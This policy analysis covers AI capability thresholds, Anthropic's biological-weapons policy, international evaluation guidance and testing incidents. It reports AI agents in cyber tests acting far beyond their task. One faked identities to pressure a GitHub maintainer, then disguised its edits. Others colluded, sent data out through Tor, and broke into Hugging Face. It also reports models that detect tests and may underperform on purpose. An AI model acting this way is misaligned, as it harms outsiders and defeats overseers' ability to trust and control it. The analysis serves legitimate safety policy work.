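Zero Energy has no defenders, and Astra's flat evasion score makes this the most serious reason to doubt the test as a guide to real attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice and cut off access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the tests aimed to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route on their own. Doing so unnoticed would be a further ability. The result therefore overstates the danger to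 a company with round-the-clock monitoring, though nobody has measured by how much. It overstates the danger less for companies with weaker protection. According to 정, the NCSC assesses that the latest models can already break into some company networks independently, given the security that companies actually have.

Under-elicitation biases the result the other way, making models look less capable than they are. AISI accepts that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve performance, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Under-elicitation matters little for the two Astra models, which had already solved the range, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might partly reflect how AISI ran it.

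Making the tests safer can add to the problem, because a tester that withholds a tool from the model measures a weaker attacker than the one it is worried about. In the July test runs that went wrong, AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the sensible precautions the institute took before resuming most of its work around the start of October, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of runs.

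Saturation and leakage distort test scores in different ways. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze about OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Part of that gap may exist because descriptions of the older flaws were in Astra's training data, and part because the newer flaws are harder. Saturation is the lesser problem for a rule with a fixed threshold, because a model with a perfect score has still crossed the threshold, even if the score can no longer be used to rank it against others. Leakage is worse because it can push a model over the threshold without the underlying ability. Zero Energy had no planted route, so there was no ready-made answer to leak, and time and cost still distinguish the two Astra models.

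A person or program also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) treats the validity of an agent test as the product of validity at three stages: the tasks, the simulated users or surroundings, and the scoring. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the final score keeps at most 42%. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound and could not quantify the scoring stage for any of the benchmarks examined. Caban also cites a study with more direct evidence of trouble, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

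Caban proposes a minimum level of agreement between judges for scores that decide whether a model can be deployed or complies with a rule. The minimum is 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This matters little for Zero Energy, because a model either gained control of the research area or did not. Its router mistake was a fault in the task, so even perfect scoring would not have corrected it. Refusal rates depend much more on judgment, since a judge must decide whether a partial or vague answer counts as help. A rule about safeguards would therefore benefit more from Caban's minimum than a rule about hacking ability would.

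Evaluation awareness is a growing problem for tests of behaviour. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from software tools can reveal the test. As well as testing models, OpenAI monitors them during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. But monitoring may also become less reliable. The pre-release testing described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that models are losing some of the properties that monitoring depends on.

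A model can behave cautiously because it has noticed a test, but it cannot fake taking over a network. In a capability test, awareness of the test matters mainly because the model might fail on purpose. A failure like Sol's could in principle be deliberate, but this possibility gives no reason to doubt the Astra successes. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a success on a range than to a failure, as long as the tester has checked for cheating and for mistakes in the set-up.

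### How quickly a threshold ages

METR, an independent evaluator, tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. In effect, this is Irregular's method with difficulty measured in human hours and a 50% cut-off. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

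Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold in two. If a legislature set a threshold at eight hours when the best model could manage one, models would reach it in less than eleven months, possibly before the law took effect. AISI estimates cyber ability separately, and gentic.news reports that between November 2025 and February 2026 the institute cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. Doubling every 4.7 months is slower but still means almost sixfold growth in a year.

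Zero Energy took five months to build, according to 정. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, solved it in every completed run.

An old threshold can still trigger a duty after models pass it, because the danger it marks remains. But once every leading model is above the threshold, a regulator cannot use the test to identify which of them need stronger protection than the rest, and needs a harder one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models the economics of producing such a test. A test item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and the cost of writing such items rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer experts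 can write them. Private producers also capture only part of the benefit of a good test, so they invest too little. These are reasons to fund ranges publicly and to include the cost of replacing them in the budget of any regulator that relies on them.

### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that replacing tests that are no longer useful misses the underlying problem. They think AI tests are part of the system they are meant to check, because the competition that drives development also shapes the tests and the response to them. They argue that Goodhart's law is harder to escape in AI than elsewhere because benchmark results feed back into training, so a model can adapt to a test without anyone planning it. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, engineers had to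 write software that recognised a test and changed how the car ran, but an AI model might learn to do the equivalent by itself. Gasser and his colleagues think better tests slow this loss of usefulness but cannot stop it.

They conclude that measurement is unstable, not that it is useless. They want regulators to use several measures that constrain each other, and evaluators with different incentives. They also want regular checks on whether each test still tracks what it was designed to track. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone revalidates it. More fundamentally, they want oversight to specify who makes decisions and what counts as evidence of harm, and to rely less on numbers chosen in advance.

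The trap is a serious problem for scores that developers want to raise and for behaviour that models can imitate. It is less of a problem for a test like Zero Energy. Developers facing restrictions have little reason to train for a higher hacking score, although some customers will pay for cyber skills. And a model that learned to break into unfamiliar networks to pass the test would have acquired the ability the test measures. The remaining way to cheat is to score low, through careless elicitation or deliberate failure. A government tester with its own tools and access to the model without safeguards can deal with careless elicitation, but deliberate failure is harder to detect.

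Secrecy and renewal can slow the decay further. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends independently governed, protected pools of live test items, with public procedures but private questions. This fits well with a sunset clause, which would have to last months rather than years at the pace METR reports. A test that stayed valid for two years would be used on models with a hundred times the time horizon of those it was built for.

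The proposal to rely less on fixed numbers is harder to reconcile with enforcement. A review panel can usefully examine harm after a model is in use, but a rule that restricts a model's release needs a condition that the developer and the regulator can both check. A cyber range provides such a condition, even if the range has to be replaced often.

Safeguards have no equivalent. Developers want a high refusal rate and can train against jailbreaks they already know, and models may recognise the test. The trap is therefore most serious for the second half of OpenAI's framework. A regulator could reasonably use a cyber range to decide when a duty begins, but would have much weaker evidence that the developer had met it.

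## Anthropic's biological weapons thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has to judge a model's biological weapons risk from exams, expert exercises and trials in which people plan laboratory work with the model's help, because nobody can let a model help make a weapon to see whether it works. These methods don't give a clear pass or fail, as Zero Energy does. Anthropic then decides which safeguards the model needs under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

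The RSP began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. A company can make such commitments before it knows when the capability will arrive, and it doesn't have to apply the safeguards to weaker models that don't need them. The commitments must also cover what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. In that case, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm.

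Other developers adopted similar policies. METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they tend to include capability thresholds, protection for model weights, deployment safeguards and conditions for stopping. But each company words its own thresholds, so two companies with equally capable models can reach different conclusions about what they have promised to do.

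### The two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of new ones. Anthropic has in mind a model that would let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

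| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, deployment | Filters on requests and answers, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks | A strong case that individuals and small teams do not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-1, model weights | Keep or improve its existing security controls | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
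| CB-2, deployment | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers | Safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat reliably |
| CB-2, model weights | No stated increase | Security roughly at RAND's level SL4 |

Anthropic calls its existing package ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The filters are classifiers, separate AI programs that screen conversations as they happen.

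Anthropic expects to carry out the plan in the middle column whatever its competitors do, but it says it cannot commit to the right-hand column on its own. So if Anthropic found that a model had reached CB-2, it would not be obliged to protect the weights any better. Reaching the threshold might not change deployment much either, because Anthropic already restricts dual-use biology research on its recent models as a precaution.

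### Security levels defined by the attacker

RAND, a US research organisation, proposed its security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes the attacker that a developer should be able to resist. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations, which RAND estimates would involve about a hundred skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million. SL5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps a thousand people and $1 billion.

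Defining security by the attacker it must stop helps a rule-maker because the requirement stays the same when technology changes, but it makes compliance harder to check. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security, and an auditor rarely has the resources to imitate a state's hacking operation. A regulator would need to combine test attacks by a hired team with inspection of specific controls, which RAND lists for each security level.

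Companies use the scale in different ways. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to it and recommended roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons. OpenAI's framework has its own list of controls. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs from RAND's third level on insiders. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3 for a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 must resist.

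Anthropic says that its biological threat model involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model. The first point is reasonable for CB-1, although a thief who published stolen weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The timing is harder to defend, because a company that can narrow a requirement a week before it applies has not really bound itself, even if the change has merit.

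### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Anthropic does not claim to have shown that any model reaches CB-1. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident either way, so it treats the model as having reached the threshold. Three weeks later it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests. This caution places little extra burden on Anthropic because the CB-1 protections already exist.

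The Mythos 5.1 results are the more detailed, and three automated tests bear on CB-1:

- Two long virology tasks ask the model to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- The Virology Capabilities Test is an exam that includes images. Experts average 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.
- A DNA design test checks whether the model can design fragments that assemble into a virus and also get past the screening that gene synthesis companies use. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens, and Anthropic's "low concern" mark requires all 10.

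Anthropic uses these marks to identify results that deserve attention, but none of them is the CB-1 threshold itself. The company plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work biologically.

The CB-2 decision depends much more on human judgement. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 from which Anthropic had removed the safety training, and they rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, so the ratings leave some margin below the top score. But three chemists who disagree this widely are weak evidence for a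 decision about catastrophic weapons.

Another exercise came closer to the threshold. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered pathogen. Two teams included plant disease specialists. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. CB-2 similarly describes a model substituting for expertise. However, the teams produced only plans, and the specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

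Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold because it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement, misjudged its own reliability, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. The company acknowledges that most of the experts used a version without safety training, which may have made some of these faults worse. If so, the released model may be closer to the threshold than the exercises suggest, and a thief who retrained stolen weights more carefully might get better results than the testers did.

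*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. One set of teams worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with its predecessor, Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which means the plans were still unlikely to work.

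Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but it has not said what feasibility score would have changed that decision, so outsiders cannot tell by what margin. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks for that score, and describes the assessments as "a function of vibes". He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic says in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That fairly describes the science, but it leaves outsiders without a number they can hold Anthropic to.

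### Exams, uplift and real-world risk

CB-1 concerns uplift, which depends on the user as well as on the model's knowledge. The user has to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and do the physical work. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The same model can therefore give an expert more uplift than a beginner, even though the beginner needs it more.

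Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 show how far exam scores and uplift can diverge. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, it scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average. In a separate trial, people used it to write virology protocols, which averaged 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5, so the trial's results did not always improve with newer models.

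Someone with a written protocol may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with AI models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from a DNA copy of its genome. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants had AI help.

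The main outcome was completing the core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) managed. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.059). In a further analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish.

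This result is good evidence that a mid-2025 model with a high exam score could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models gave no help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. AI help could have doubled the success rate, and a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

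The result is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. At METR's estimated pace, the time horizon on mostly software tasks would have grown about twentyfold between the summer of 2025 and November 2026. Skill in guiding laboratory work may have improved more slowly, since a model cannot practise it as it can practise writing code. Only a new trial would show how much it has improved. Users have also had another year to learn how to get good help from the models.

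Real-world risk also depends on factors that exams and uplift trials don't measure, such as how many people try, what materials they can buy and whether safeguards stop them. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the malicious activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some people do try. Rare successes matter most and are the hardest to study. If 1,000 people attempted an attack and a model raised each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. A trial with 153 participants would almost certainly record no successes in either group, and even one with several thousand would probably record too few to compare the groups.

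Rules should still target uplift, because it is closer to the harm than an exam score is. But Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended, when developers had already released newer models. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A regulator could not sensibly require a new laboratory trial before every release. It could instead require one every year or so and use the results to check how scores on quicker tests relate to uplift. The quicker tests would then determine when a duty begins, with a safety margin for the months since the last trial.

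### How the promises changed

Anthropic loosened its first commitments within about a year. Version 1.0 required tests every three months, with a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold.

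Each change had a technical reason. Testers had rushed to meet the three-month deadline, and nobody could reliably predict how much a model would improve with more computing power. But the new version also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had broken its commitments, because a date is easier to check than the quality of an argument.

The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic still promises to maintain at least ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds, regardless of what its competitors do.

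Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, because a dangerous model from any company can cause the harm that a pause is meant to prevent. But the change weakens the original purpose of an if-then commitment, which was to decide in advance what to do when stopping became difficult.

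Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. But these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so reaching CB-2 would not by itself trigger them.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, responded to readers who found parts of the new text unclear. It stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, which Anthropic could have done anyway. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, more power over outside reviews. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report, but reduced the number of employees entitled to see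 the full text.

Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, rewrote CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification. However, the new wording requires a model to give more help before it reaches the threshold, because a model can assist a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach CB-2, a finding that would have been difficult to defend under the old wording.

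Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the definitions have become more detailed. Detail usually makes a rule easier to enforce, but only if the same definition applies before and after the test, and Anthropic can change its definitions with its board's approval. He also finds it odd that the company leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, and complains that it partly concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions.

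### Who could enforce the policy

For now, Anthropic mostly enforces these thresholds itself. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust receive the decision, but they must explicitly approve it only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other developers already create. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. A full outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, so a biology threshold does not trigger one. The trust can ask for a review at any time.

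This system has uncovered at least one serious lapse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters did not screen contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. The policy sets no penalty for such a failure. The company can comply either by keeping the safeguards described in a risk report or by reporting where it has departed from them, so the disclosure, though better than silence, also counts as compliance.

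Outsiders have trouble judging even the changes that Anthropic announces. In the same month, the company changed Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, to block about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted to stop blocking harmless work, and it still blocks requests in risky fields such as virology. Anthropic has promised filters "at least as robust" as its first ones, meaning at least as hard to evade. The 85% figure measures only how often the filters block requests, so it can't show whether Anthropic kept that promise.

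Anthropic has also set itself public goals, including building an internal system that matched or outperformed all the participants in its reward programme at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. The goal was specific enough to check, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

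Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Laws in California and New York go part of the way by binding developers to the plans they publish. For legal purposes, Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which contains the same two biological thresholds. A state could use such a law against a company that switched off a safeguard it had promised to maintain. Proving that a company was wrong to decide that a model fell short of CB-2 would be much harder, because the threshold has no numerical cutoff and the company chose the experts.

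## Best practice written by the government testing institutes

An outsider can dispute a company's verdict on its own model only if there is some agreement on how to test models. Government testing institutes are trying to reach that agreement first and leave binding rules for later. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and have since renamed it and shifted its focus to the science of measurement.

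NAAIMES's members completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is written for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the model's answers.

### How to run a benchmark

NAAIMES wants evaluators to begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then look for existing benchmarks that fit, and check whether the difficulty is suitable and whether the answers may have leaked into training data. Every model should be scored the same way, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. A regulator who wants to know a model's full ability therefore has to accept that two models may be tested slightly differently.

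Adapting the prompts can also distort the result. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on the same 25 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt it gets. If the results are independent, the best of the ten prompts will score about 65% on average, purely by luck. NAAIMES calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

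- two to five questions for exploring by hand
- typically 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- typically 20–30% for the reported score, which testers do not look at while tuning

Reserving 20% to 30% of a 100-question benchmark for the final score leaves only 20 to 30 unseen questions. If a model gets about half of 25 questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. NAAIMES says percentage splits are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set usually matters more. A binding rule would therefore work better if it set a minimum number of unseen questions instead of a percentage.

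Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and which company ran the model. The company matters because the same model can perform noticeably differently with two providers, for instance if one runs a compressed version. When a language model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its decisions. A regulator could turn these recommendations into duties with little rewriting, since an inspector can check whether the logs exist and whether the tester kept the final questions separate.

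### What the guidance leaves out

The document does not cover agents, safeguards, expert assessments, uplift trials or tests of how models tend to behave, nor does it explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It would therefore help someone run a virology exam, but it does not cover a cyber range like Zero Energy or the expert exercises behind Anthropic's biology decisions. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

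Even for automated tests, NAAIMES has not settled whether a version that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured ability, and even how fast the leading models seem to improve. A test that uses less computing power could therefore leave a dangerous model below a threshold. There is also no established way to measure evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words.

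On the question about money, France's institute suggests that evaluators ask which results would change a decision, start with light tests, and go deeper where those show a signal. This is sensible for research, but under a binding rule a developer that wanted a low score could stop after a weak first test. Canada's institute favours publishing methods but withholding dangerous biological or cyber data and details of jailbreaks.

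### NIST's guidance and testing platform

Much of the international NAAIMES document builds on the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on benchmark evaluation. NIST's guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, is broader. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, and measure and manage the risk before release. NIST issued drafts of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and January 2025. Both NIST documents are voluntary.

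NIST is also building a testing service. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the AI Technology Evaluation, announced in July, will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If developers have never seen the data, their models are less likely to have trained on the answers. The grades would not be binding until a law or a buyer required a minimum score.

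Jake Taylor, who established NIST's AI testing centre, wants the centre to publish a tier of evaluations alongside the government's classified cyber testing. In Tech Policy Press, he proposes starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing synthetic material. The results would show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Taylor now runs Axiomatic AI, so he may have a commercial interest in how the government tests AI.

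Taylor compares AI testing with chip manufacturing, where measuring a wafer at every step lets the manufacturer find out which step went wrong while it can still act, rather than learning only at the end that the wafer failed. He thinks the government erred in 2023 by not placing evaluators inside and alongside the leading AI companies, and he wants Congress to pay for such teams now. He rejects a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the companies, because it would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. Taylor's own plan has a milder version of this problem. Public funding would help, but embedded evaluators would still depend on the developer's cooperation every day.

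### Risks before release

Measuring earlier matters because developers use their newest models before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, puts this internal period at weeks or months. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A test that a developer must pass before release gives no protection during that time, when the model may already be working with the company's code and computers.

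Internal testing can also harm outsiders. During a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in on its own, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own tests, according to Taylor's article.

The British government has responded with a programme of voluntary best practice. On 22 September the prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. On 12 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a statement on the practices and controls it considers most urgent. AISI is mainly concerned with risks that emerge during development, and *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the statement as guidance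 on gaps that appear during training and evaluation. AISI wants to develop the practices with companies.

OpenAI had used stronger language two weeks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

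A rule for this period needs a trigger other than release, such as the first internal use of a model or a fixed point in its training. It also needs tests that developers can repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours, so a developer could run a similar test several times during training. Repeating exercises that need panels of biologists would be much harder. California, New York and the EU's code of practice have a less demanding requirement, that developers have plans for managing the risks of internal use.

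### When the test itself is dangerous

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, gives a fuller account of the July test runs that went wrong. AISI was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious case was the malicious code change on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

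One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This was a security failure, and it also undermined the test as a measurement, because the usual calculation of a success rate requires independent runs and these were no longer independent.

The agents had internet access and no cyber filters, and nobody had told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing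 it.

The changes AISI made while it paused testing amount to a first draft of a conduct standard. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default. Live monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the task, and extra checks should confirm that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. The National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI, and some of the security work was unfinished when most testing resumed.

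NAAIMES's international guidance from the same month recommends disabling internet access where it is not essential, but mainly to stop models from looking up answers, so it would have helped only by accident. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, addressed the danger to outsiders directly. Its *Securing AI testing environments* tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, issue short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

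These precautions would be easier to enforce than a capability threshold, because an inspector can check whether credentials expire and whether a shutdown works. But they don't solve every problem with test environments. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in an isolated computing environment (sandbox) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. An agent that can work this out may also realise it is being tested.

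The incident also matters for legislators. A law requiring developers to hand over models with their filters off would increase the number of places where such models run, so it would have to bind the government's testers as well as the companies.

### Waiting for better tests, or acting now

The case for waiting is that a premature standard could make a bad test compulsory. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) set out four qualities that evaluations of general-purpose AI should have. The results should be true of the test setting, hold outside it, and be reproducible, and other organisations should be able to run the test. But they warned that rigid standards could hold back better methods and even do harm, and proposed a panel of independent researchers to keep the standards current. AISI has been similarly cautious. According to the law firm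 Burges Salmon, AISI earlier held that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

The July incident supports this caution. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in frontier evaluations. A detailed standard written that spring might well have required both for realism, and laboratories would then have needed the law amended to make their tests safer.

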